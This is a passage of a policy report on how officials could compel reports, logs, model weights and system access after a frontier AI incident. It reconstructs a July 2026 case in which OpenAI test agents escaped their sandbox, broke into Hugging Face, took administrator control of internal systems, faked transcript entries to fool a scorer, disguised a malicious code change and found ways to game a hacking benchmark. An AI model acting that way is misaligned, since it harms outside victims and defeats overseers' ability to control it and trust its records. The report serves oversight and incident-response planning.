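The table below shows when each report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due if OpenAI's knowledge dates from 20 July, the day it compared findings with Hugging Face. It treats every law and proposal as having been in force.

| Law or proposal | Deadline | Report due | Would the attack have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | 21 July | Mostly not, because it covers publicly deployed systems |
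| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably, as a loss of control |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | Not yet in force |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Possibly |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, or sooner for ongoing harm | 27 July | Probably, though OpenAI could cite an exclusion for some tests |
| Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 4 August | Disputed, because it excludes structured testing |
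| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | Probably not, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |

Nearly all of these reports would have been due after OpenAI publicly named its models as responsible on 21 July. They could still have given officials details that OpenAI had not published, but officials would not have learned any sooner whose agents were responsible. The reporting deadlines would have started to run only with the finding on 20 July, whereas an official with an information power could have started questioning developers on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

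This head start could have saved at most four days. To save all four, an official would have had to read the disclosure immediately, know which companies to ask, and get them to search properly the same day.

A fast report would also have gone out of date quickly. A report filed on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act's deadline, would have omitted the saved version of the unreleased model that OpenAI found six days later. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required OpenAI to file a supplement about it, while under the FRONTIER Act an official might have had to request that information.

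The comparison also depends heavily on treating 20 July as the date OpenAI learned of the incident. That is reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, but a monitoring alert had already led staff to misbehaving agents on 27 June. If what they found was reportable under the AI Incident Reporting Act as an attempt to get around safeguards, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack began. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings a report forward by 12 days. Counting the June alert as an incident would have brought the report forward by 23 days, from 27 July to 4 July, and warned the government before anyone outside OpenAI was hurt.

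OpenAI could have resisted that reading. The bill excludes behaviour "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act if it were. The tests were designed to elicit hacking, but hardly an escape from the test itself. A court might also have to decide whether the company "knows" what only one of its teams has seen, which was the situation at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a large company could stay within the law largely because its teams don't share information.

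Ortega's definition might have produced the earliest report if it had covered internal testing, a possible extension the paper mentions. A claim that test agents cannot reach the internet would have failed in late May, when one team first saw them reach it, and the 24 hours would have started then.

### From report to subpoena under CIRCIA

American cybersecurity law already has a model for turning a routine report into a demand. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would also administer the Kill Switch Act. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of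 making it.

If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company has failed to report an incident it should have reported, the U.S. Code allows the director to ask the company for information. A news story can be enough to justify the request. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena for whatever is needed to establish whether an incident occurred, fill in the missing report and assess the danger to national security, the economy or public health. If the company still refuses, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue to enforce the subpoena, and a court can punish further refusal as contempt.

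The law gives companies more protection if they answer the first request. Federal, state and local governments generally may not use a company's report, or its answer to the initial request, to regulate it or bring an enforcement action against it. A company that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection, because the director may pass the information it provides to prosecutors or regulators. Even when a company reports promptly, the government may use its report to prosecute crimes arising from the incident.

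The design would need two changes for an AI crisis. The first is to the trigger, because CISA can start the process only when it thinks a company has failed to report. On 16 July no developer had obviously failed to report the Hugging Face attack, since none had connected the attack to its own models. An AI version should let officials question any developer that may hold relevant records, whether or not it has missed a reporting deadline.

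The waiting times would also have to be much shorter. A company that formed a reasonable belief on Monday morning would have until Thursday morning to report. If it said nothing, CISA could send a request that day but could not issue a subpoena until Sunday. Even if an official could have skipped the first stage and sent requests on 16 July, the first subpoenas could not have gone out until 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the connection itself. In an emergency, the gap between request and subpoena should be a few hours, at least for simple questions such as whether a model is still running.

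CIRCIA's reporting duty has not yet taken effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for a final rule, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. It then missed its own September 2026 target, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 10 November. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

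Part of the reason may be CIRCIA's breadth. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less burden. Rules for a handful of frontier developers should be easier to write, but the AI bills also depend on agencies writing them. The Kill Switch Act's reporting duty would begin only after Homeland Security issued a rule, and the department would have 90 days to do so. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models the AI Incident Reporting Act covers, and the same period to set up the FRONTIER Act's reporting system. Congress could avoid much of the risk of delay by writing a basic duty that applies from the day the law passes and leaving only the details to the agencies.

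For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, which relies on voluntary reports from other organisations. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, partly to help connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. In July, reports from Hugging Face and the four other services that OpenAI's models had entered might have allowed CISA to link the intrusions before OpenAI's logs revealed the connection, if the victims had noticed them.

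### Protecting companies that report early

Compulsory powers could make companies less candid. A company that expects its first report to lead to a subpoena, a fine and a lawsuit has good reason to have its lawyers write the report, disclose as little as the form allows and wait until the deadline to submit it. It might also investigate less, because its reporting deadline depends on what it knows. A company that reports voluntarily to an agency it trusts may well share more information sooner.

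Several of these laws and bills respond by restricting what governments can do with a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes furthest. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer. Commerce would have to allow for reports that are incomplete because the facts are not yet known. Officials could still use the information to enforce the reporting duty and to respond to a danger, which should allow them to act on it in an emergency. A victim could still sue over the incident using other evidence, but that evidence might be hard to find when most of it belongs to the developer.

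Moran's bill may protect too much information. It lets Commerce subpoena records to check whether a company has complied, but its restrictions apply to all information "submitted under this section". A company could argue that this includes subpoenaed records. If so, it would lose little by waiting for a subpoena, a delay that CIRCIA discourages.

The FRONTIER Act gives companies that report incidents much less protection. Commerce would have to keep reports secure and limit them to staff who need them, but the reporting section does not stop anyone from using a report against the company that sent it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. After California's lawsuit over OpenAI's agents, the company's lawyers would presumably read every draft with that legal risk in mind. The bill's penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation would push companies to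 report on time, but would not ensure that their reports are open and useful.

The laws and bills offer little evidence of how much compulsion reduces candour, and CIRCIA cannot yet provide any because its reporting duty has not begun. The worry that compulsion makes companies less candid seems reasonable when they could be punished for what they disclose, but weaker when they only have to answer questions. A company has less reason to hide information if it knows regulators cannot use its prompt answers against it, and an official who can ask questions does not depend on the company to report. CIRCIA offers the better model, giving strong protection to companies that report early or answer the first request and much less to those that make the government go to court.

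## Logs and evaluation results

An official who wants to check a company's incident report needs the underlying records, mainly logs and evaluation results. A large developer usually has plenty of both. In the Hugging Face case, the harder problems were saving the records before someone wiped the machines, working out which ones mattered, and reading them in time.

### What an AI service records

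An AI agent reasons in writing, sends a command to a tool, reads the result and repeats this, sometimes thousands of times. The developer's software saves these steps in order in a file called a transcript. Other systems keep their own records of, for example, which account logged in or which internet address a machine contacted. The retention periods below are rough, because each company sets its own and a contract can change them.

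| Record | What it can help to prove | How long it usually lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What someone asked the model to do, and its answer | Often about 30 days for business customers | Leaves out anything that happened elsewhere |
| Tool calls | Which commands an agent issued and what came back | As long as the transcript | An agent with enough access can falsify them |
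| Messages between agents | Whether agents worked together, and on what | Until someone clears the service they used | Agents may use several channels |
| Written reasoning | The reasons a model gave for its actions | As long as the transcript, if the developer saves it | May be incomplete or hard to interpret |
| Account and network records | Which account or machine connected to what, and when | Weeks or months for network traffic, often years for billing | Rarely show the content |
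| Training and evaluation records | What a model could do, and whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Months or longer, at the developer's discretion | A score can hide how the model achieved it |

Research records can go back months. OpenAI dated the first file that agents wrote to its internal software repository to 20 April, three months before it connected its agents with the attack.

A log is more convincing when a second party holds a matching one. Hugging Face recovered a record of the attackers' actions from logs on an outside machine where the agents had been running code, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It then matched those actions to its own platform's logs, so an agent that wanted to hide a step would have had to falsify both sets of logs.

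### When the developer has no logs

Some business customers have no-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts or outputs. An official investigating such a customer would probably still find account details, payments, and the times and sizes of requests. These records might show that the customer used a model heavily during an attack, but not what it used the model for. The customer may have kept its own logs, but officials may not be able to rely on them if the customer is a suspect.

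If a customer runs a model on its own machines, the developer may have no record of its use. Hugging Face analysed the attack this way, using GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company saw a benefit in keeping the attacker data, and the credentials it mentioned, on its own systems. An attacker who ran the same model privately could hide its use from the developer too. Investigators would then have to rely on the victim's logs, network records and anything a cloud company had kept.

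A government can't use emergency powers to obtain logs that were never made. A law could require providers to keep a basic record of agents' tool calls for a few months, even if their contracts promise not to keep logs. But this would weaken a promise that hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want, so the requirement might be worth imposing only for the most capable agents.

### Why preservation comes first

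An official should halt the deletion of data before asking for anything else. Systems delete data automatically on a schedule, and incident responders also destroy evidence when they repair compromised machines. On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled machines that they knew the agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the surrounding systems, including storage. Hugging Face also rebuilt its affected machines. Both companies were right to do this, but an investigator would want a copy of each machine first.

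In an AI incident, the AI systems under investigation may be able to alter the evidence. METR worked from a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI had made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A copy made on 16 July would at least have been free of any changes they made on the 19th.

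Preservation intrudes much less than disclosure, because the company keeps the copy and no outsider reads it. If the suspicion is wrong, the company can delete the copy. The drawbacks are that storage is expensive at this scale, copies may contain working passwords, and users' deleted conversations survive for longer than they expected. These seem tolerable for a few weeks, so an official should be able to order preservation on much weaker evidence than disclosure would require. The Kill Switch Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would require a company to preserve "telemetry" only after an emergency order, and it does not define the term.

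### From a freeze to a usable copy

After the freeze, the official has to specify which period and systems the request covers. On 16 July, a 30-day period would have gone back only to mid-June and missed the agents' first message board in May. A 90-day period would just have included the file from 20 April. An official could not have known these dates in advance, so it makes sense to freeze logs from a long period and then ask to see those from a short one.

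Naming the systems is also hard, because agents communicate wherever one can leave something for another to find. These agents set up at least one board before the main one, and they also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face. A demand should therefore cover any place where agents could exchange data, as well as the systems the official can name.

How the company searches matters just as much. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by looking for signs of particular steps in the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board during the test, and the results covered a little over 90% of the board's activity.

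METR checked the larger collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. An official could require the same check without knowing much about the company's systems.

When the company makes its copy, it should calculate a hash for each file and give the hashes to the authority immediately, even if it keeps the files themselves. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If the hash still matches a month later, nobody has changed the file since the company copied it, but the contents may have been false to begin with.

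The usefulness of a handover can depend on the format of the data. The full copy of the message board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of larger files. METR had to reassemble these fragments to recover roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. A company could have complied with a demand for the board by handing over all 20 million entries, but the official would have been able to read almost none of them.

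The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When tested against known times, its estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, which is good enough for most purposes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An official trying to establish which agent started something would want exact times, which a developer can easily supply only if it recorded them.

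The company should also list what is missing and why. Many of the transcripts lacked small sections, partly because agents' working environments had reset and lost recent activity. One agent found messages it had written but had no memory of sending. If nobody explains such a gap, an investigator may not be able to tell whether it came from a reset or a cover-up.

### How far to trust a transcript

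Some agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands, so they could make their transcripts show one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

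OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It states that none of the tampering its staff observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two findings may concern different logs or different attempts, but the published reports don't make clear whether they do. An investigator could check a doubtful entry against network records or the logs of the service that received the command, since those would be harder for an agent to reach.

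In this case, the agents were surprisingly candid in their written reasoning about cheating and faking their own records. METR searched for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. This makes the reasoning valuable for reconstructing motives, which are rarely clear from the commands alone. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics, so anyone reading only the label would have thought it harmless.

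Investigators should not assume that agents will write down their intentions as openly next time. METR suspects that the agents were unconcerned about having their reasoning read partly because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. If a developer penalised a model during training for reasoning about misbehaviour, the model could learn to leave such reasoning out of what it writes. Models can also omit things that influenced them. A written plan to break into a server is therefore good evidence that the agent meant to do it, but the absence of a plan is weak evidence of innocence.

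The reasoning also helps only if someone checks it. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning automatically, but focused mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. After the incident, it searched millions of past runs.

### What a test score leaves out

A published evaluation summary usually gives a score and a short description of the test. The raw results include every attempt, the exact instructions, the tools and time allowed, which safeguards were on, and how the developer decided what counted as a pass.

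ExploitGym, the hacking test in the July incident, shows why an investigator needs these details. An agent passes by retrieving hidden data called a flag. The instructions required agents to get the flag by attacking one specified weakness, but METR understood that OpenAI's scorer never checked how they got it. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, and their scores would not have shown whether they could carry out the attack. They held back only because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts.

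The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, but OpenAI's models have solved all but 22% of the tasks (198) at least once. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks by another route. Nobody could tell which from the scores, but the transcripts of the passes might show it.

Failed runs were even more important. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that unsolved 22%. Most of the trouble started with these tasks, because agents that could not solve a task looked for a way around it. A results table shows these tasks only as a row of zeros, which a reader would naturally take as evidence of what the models could not do.

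The test conditions also affect how far a result applies to the version customers use. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the board, and some had a far larger allowance than any OpenAI product offers. The same model might have looked well behaved in a test with a small allowance. An official deciding about the customer version needs the results under both sets of conditions.

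Training records can help explain why a model misbehaves. OpenAI found that an agent in an earlier training exercise, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, but accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In an emergency, the test conditions and failed runs are more urgent than training records.

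Even a detailed outside report cannot replace the raw records. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. An official with an information power would need to see the rest.

### Reading 70,000 messages

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files sent by the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. At one minute each, 70,000 items would take about 1,167 hours to review. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days would need just over seven days, while the break-in at Hugging Face took about three days.

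One minute each is probably optimistic, because the agents wrote many of their messages as long strings of capitals and abbreviations, which METR's researchers found hard to understand without a lot of context. The transcripts would take far longer to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, twenty people reading 250 words a minute would need more than 400 working days to read them all.

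Automated search can make log analysis much faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its record of the attack in hours instead of the usual days. METR's three researchers produced their analysis in six days on site, plus some writing time elsewhere, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An authority could not assume it would get the same capacity at short notice.

An authority might not be able to use an ordinary commercial model. Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) reported were Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. METR ran into similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. An authority should therefore arrange access to a suitable model before a crisis and test it on old attack logs.

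Automated search also makes mistakes that a competent person probably wouldn't. One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One played down the deception in the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and when METR asked for a second review, another agent suggested that the first had overstated it.

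Small changes in the criteria for an automated search can greatly change its results. METR's final search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. An official who received only one of these figures might draw the wrong conclusion.

METR did most of this analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. An authority could reduce this risk by running the same search with a model from another developer and having people read the passages where the two models disagree.

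People should also read a random sample of what the search rejected, since errors there would otherwise go unnoticed. Testing the search on known cases also helps. METR's search for falsified records, for example, missed one that the researchers already knew about, by the agent that had founded the message board. With checks like these, an official could reasonably use automated findings to choose the next question or to justify a short-term restriction. But someone should read the original log before accusing a company of anything.

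## Access to model weights and running systems

Logs record what a model has done, but officials usually have to test the model itself to find out what it could do next. Their access can range from opening a customer account to taking away a copy of the weights. Deeper access can help them answer harder questions, but it also makes the model easier to steal or misuse.

### Six levels of access

The times below are rough estimates for a company that cooperates.

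| Level of access | Question it helps to answer | Time to arrange | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the public service | What can customers make the model do? | Minutes | Little that a customer couldn't see |
| Querying without safeguards | What can the model itself do? | Hours to days | Dangerous answers, and a login worth stealing |
| Fine-tuning | What could a thief or a customer turn it into? | Days | An altered model that may refuse nothing |
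| Inspecting internal computation on the company's premises | Is the model hiding something? Would a restriction work? | One or two days | The company's methods, to a few visitors |
| Remote inspection in a secured environment | The same questions, with repeated tests | Weeks or months to build, then hours | Data that could help someone reconstruct the model |
| Taking a copy of the weights | Any of these, even if the company stops cooperating | Minutes to copy, months to prepare to use it | The whole model |

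Querying the public service would not have helped much in July 2026. An official with a customer account could have used GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, but not the unreleased model that ran most of the attacking agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider can also update a model without telling anyone, so an investigator who repeats a test a week later may be testing a different version. Outsiders have no standard way to confirm which version produced a response.

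Most outside evaluators still get only black-box access, meaning they can query a model but do nothing else with it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This access is much more useful with the safeguards off. If a model refuses to write an attack, the official learns that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the attack. Large developers often have an unguarded version for their own tests, as OpenAI did, so they could provide access quickly. The official needs to ask before the company deactivates the model, which OpenAI had done by the time METR's researchers arrived.

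Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further on new examples, can remove its refusals and bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls fine-tuning especially valuable for models that users can modify. In a crisis, it matters most if someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the model too, and it can probably wait if the weights are safe.

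White-box access lets an investigator inspect a model's weights and internal computation. The investigator can read activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model answers a question.

None of this reliably shows whether a model is still running somewhere else in the company. To find out, an investigator needs access to the machines, including the list of active jobs and the contents of memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some of the evidence closest to an incident, such as activations and the exact text a model was given, exists only briefly, and companies rarely save it. Switching off a machine destroys the contents of its memory. Cutting its network connection but leaving the power on would often stop the attack and preserve that evidence, at least for long enough to copy it.

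### What white-box access adds

The newest results come from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November. They trained small detectors, called probes, to carry out three auditing tasks, and varied each probe's size, its level of access to the target model and the number of queries available to it. For two of the tasks, they scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

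One task was to tell whether a language model was lying. On average across four models, giving a probe access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised its score by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). Access to one layer can therefore save officials a lot of data collection when time is short, and a company gives away much less by exposing one layer than by handing over the model. The benefit varied by model, with full access raising the score by 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma.

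These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes with full access on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model gave a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. More training data often worsened results on new lies. A model in a real crisis would probably deceive in a way nobody had trained a probe to catch. The agents in July falsified transcripts to fool an automated scorer, which is unlike obeying an instruction to lie. An official could use a probe to choose which transcripts to read first, but should not clear a model because a probe found nothing.

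Another task tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data they had. Access to the model's internal layers helped, but adding up the average gains from each layer gives a score of only about 0.69. The target models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a frontier model. The result still suggests that an official who distrusts the company can't tell from sending more questions whether it is reporting the model's answers honestly.

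The third task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. Inside access helped little, because the model's outputs already contained the necessary information. The same may be true of many questions about dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model can break into a server, an investigator can give it an isolated server and let it try.

White-box access also helps find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A black-box tester would have to guess that input. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that black-box tests are unlikely to find even basic backdoors, whereas white-box methods often can, though fully examining a very large model takes a lot of computing power. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query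 the model did not. But access to the training data may have helped the successful team as much as access to the weights.

Officials should therefore ask for white-box access mainly when they have reason to think the model or its developer is hiding something. Otherwise, unguarded queries may be enough, and they are quicker to arrange.

### Copying a trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 14 minutes, including a small allowance for overhead. Ten saved versions would take a little over two hours.

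Using the copy is much harder. To run it, the agency would have to load the whole terabyte into the memory of specialised chips. If each chip had 80 gigabytes, the agency would need 13 chips just to hold the weights, and more for the model's computations. The main danger in July was how hundreds of agents behaved together, and studying that would take far more chips.

The agency would also need the developer's software for running the model. Agents depend on further programs that give them tools, instructions and memory. If the agency used its own software instead, the model might run badly, or run well but behave differently than it did in the incident. An order for the weights should therefore cover all this software and its exact settings, and require the company to provide an engineer who can explain them.

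### Who should hold the weights

Giving the government a copy of a model's weights creates another target for thieves. If each store had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and the risks were independent, keeping two would raise the chance of at least one breach from 1% to almost 2%. The government's store might also be less secure, since few agencies have experience guarding model weights. An agency that held weights from several developers would be an especially attractive target. A developer can't recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can remove the model's safeguards.

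Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the protection of model weights, and routinely copying the weights would weaken that protection. But leaving the only copy with the developer is also risky. In July, agents had administrator control of some of OpenAI's internal systems, and a company under investigation might have its own reasons to alter or delete a model.

Sealed preservation deals with most of this with little effort. The company makes an encrypted copy, stores it away from the affected systems and gives the authority the copy's hash. The company and a court could each hold part of the key, so that neither could open the copy alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and keeping snapshots of saved versions. OpenAI had locked away the main model's weights by 23 July. With a hash from that day, an authority could later have confirmed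 that nobody had changed them. Nobody can learn what a model is capable of from a sealed copy, but the copy could be opened and tested later.

On-site inspection leaves the weights where they are and gets answers sooner, because the company already has the chips, the software and people who know how to use them. The main risk is that the company, which controls the equipment, could show inspectors a different model, so they should check the hash of the weights actually loaded. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two arrangements that could reassure the company: a clean room, which is an isolated environment for examining sensitive material, and a clean team, whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

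Secure enclaves could let inspectors work from elsewhere. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even whoever runs the machine can't read them, and it can produce a signed record of the software loaded into it. Inspectors could run agreed tests without seeing the weights or showing the company the test questions. But large models run across many chips, which would all need this protection, and researchers have broken several earlier enclave designs. The test results can also leak information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who can see activations and related data may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, potentially even its weights.

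In most emergencies, the best plan would be to seal a copy within the first hour or so and send inspectors to the company the next day. Enclaves are better suited to longer investigations, but they are an option only if someone has built them in advance. An authority should take a usable copy only when it can't rely on the company, perhaps because the company is obstructive or bankrupt, or has lost control of its systems.

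### Australia's three powers

The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) already lets the government move in stages from asking a company questions to operating its computers. The Act covers assets such as power grids, banks, hospitals and some data centres. Before using any of the three emergency powers in Part 3A, the Minister for Home Affairs must normally be satisfied that an incident has affected or is likely to affect one of these assets, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security. The Minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.

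| Power | Who must approve it | Further conditions | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The Minister authorises questions about the incident; the Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's top official, decides what to ask | Likely to help the response; proportionate; technically feasible | The Secretary can require information by a deadline |
| Action direction | The Minister approves the exact direction | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the direction is necessary, proportionate and feasible | The Secretary can tell the company to do something or stop doing it |
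| Intervention request | The Minister, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister | As for an action direction, plus a cyber security incident that an action direction would not resolve | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can act on the company's computers |

The ASD is Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. In an intervention, it can analyse a company's computers, disconnect or remove them, and copy, alter or delete data. Its staff can demand entry to business premises and any help they reasonably need. Police can use reasonable force against property to get them in, but nobody may use force against a person. The ASD must return computers it no longer needs, but the clause on returns doesn't mention copied data, which would be a serious omission if the ASD ever copied a model's weights.

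In urgent cases, the Minister can authorise any of these powers orally and put the authorisation in writing within 48 hours. A company normally has 24 hours to comment on a draft authorisation for an action direction or an intervention, but the Minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, after which the Minister can issue another. A chart from Australia's Department of Home Affairs shows officials seeking the company's voluntary cooperation before they use any of these powers.

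An AI law could copy some features of the information-gathering direction. The Secretary can use it to find out whether a stronger power is necessary, and can ask a series of questions under one authorisation. A company can't refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might incriminate it, but the answer is inadmissible as evidence against it in most court cases, which should encourage candour. The threshold is high for a power only to ask questions, since the Minister must already be satisfied that there is a risk of serious harm. Part 4 of the Act partly makes up for this with a power to demand documents from the operators of critical assets, which requires neither an emergency nor the Minister's approval.

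Companies have fewer ways to challenge these powers than those in the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers a hearing. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that decisions under Part 3A are not subject to Australia's main judicial review statute, though the High Court still has some constitutional power to review ministers' actions. For oversight, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security must receive a copy of each authorisation within 48 hours, and a parliamentary committee gets a report on any directions or requests.

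### Would the Act reach an AI developer?

The Act doesn't list AI models or their developers as critical infrastructure. The nearest category is a "critical data storage or processing asset". "Data processing" is a broad term, so an AI company's servers might fall into this category, but only if the company uses them wholly or mainly to handle important data for Australian governments or for operators of other critical infrastructure. That almost certainly excludes a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, though a system built for one government department might qualify.

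Location is an even bigger obstacle. The Act applies to companies outside Australia, but with narrow exceptions, assets located abroad don't count as critical infrastructure. Servers in the United States that train and run a frontier model are therefore outside the main definition, even if their owner has an office in Sydney.

The government might get round this in two ways. First, once an incident has hit a critical asset in Australia, such as a power grid, the Minister can also authorise directions about other assets that relate to a listed sector of the economy, including data processing. The Act does not expressly exclude foreign assets from this wider category, though a company could argue that a listed sector means a sector of the *Australian* economy. Second, a developer whose model helped to run the grid might count as a "managed service provider" for it, and the Secretary could then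 question the developer directly. Both arguments seem plausible, but it would be unwise to test them for the first time in an emergency.

According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI's agents also breached Australian government websites. Even this might not have triggered the emergency powers. The Act doesn't normally treat federally owned assets as critical infrastructure unless a minister has declared them or the rules list them. A commercial company that hosted the sites might be covered, but the Minister would still need to find a risk of serious harm to the country.

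The Act's definition of a cyber security incident causes a further difficulty. It depends on "unauthorised" access, which the Act defines as access caused by a *person* who is not entitled to cause it, and an AI agent is not a person. The government could reply that the developer caused the access by running the agent, and a court might well agree. The difficulty affects only ASD intervention, because the other two powers now cover any kind of serious incident. All three covered only serious cyber security incidents when Parliament created them in the Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021).

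The Act is therefore more useful as a model for drafting an AI law than as a tool for investigating a foreign developer. An AI version would need to name frontier developers and let officials question them before an incident reaches Australian infrastructure.

### When officials take the controls

The ASD may know a great deal about computer networks but very little about a particular company's AI systems. OpenAI's own engineers failed to keep the agents off the internet in early July, and outsiders would be even more likely to miss a connection between systems or disconnect a machine that held the only copy of a log.

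Rerunning a model on a government computer also carries risks. An agency that wanted to repeat OpenAI's experiment would need a more secure environment than the one the agents escaped from, and a mistake could cause a second incident. The agency could also wrongly conclude that the model was harmless if it gave the model fewer tools or less time to reason than the model had in the original incident.

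If officials cause damage, the victims may find it hard to get compensation. The Australian Act protects ASD staff from lawsuits over what they do under the intervention power, and protects a company that helps them in good faith. Without protection like this, people might be unwilling to act, but a government that takes over a system should also have a way to compensate people harmed by its mistakes.

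Australia's law reduces these dangers by making intervention the last step. *Government Assistance*, a guide from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, calls it an "absolute last resort". If a company is cooperating and able to respond, its own engineers keep operating its systems. Even during an intervention, Australian Signals Directorate staff can require the company's help. It would usually be safest for a company engineer to enter the commands while an official watched and recorded them.

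Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model and practise their emergency procedures. Officials should attend those exercises. They could then ask for a shutdown that the company had already tested, and would know which other services it would affect.

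## Testimony from staff

An official who has the logs and can test the model may still not know why the company kept it running, or which machine to disconnect first. Some staff often know these things, but nobody has written them down.

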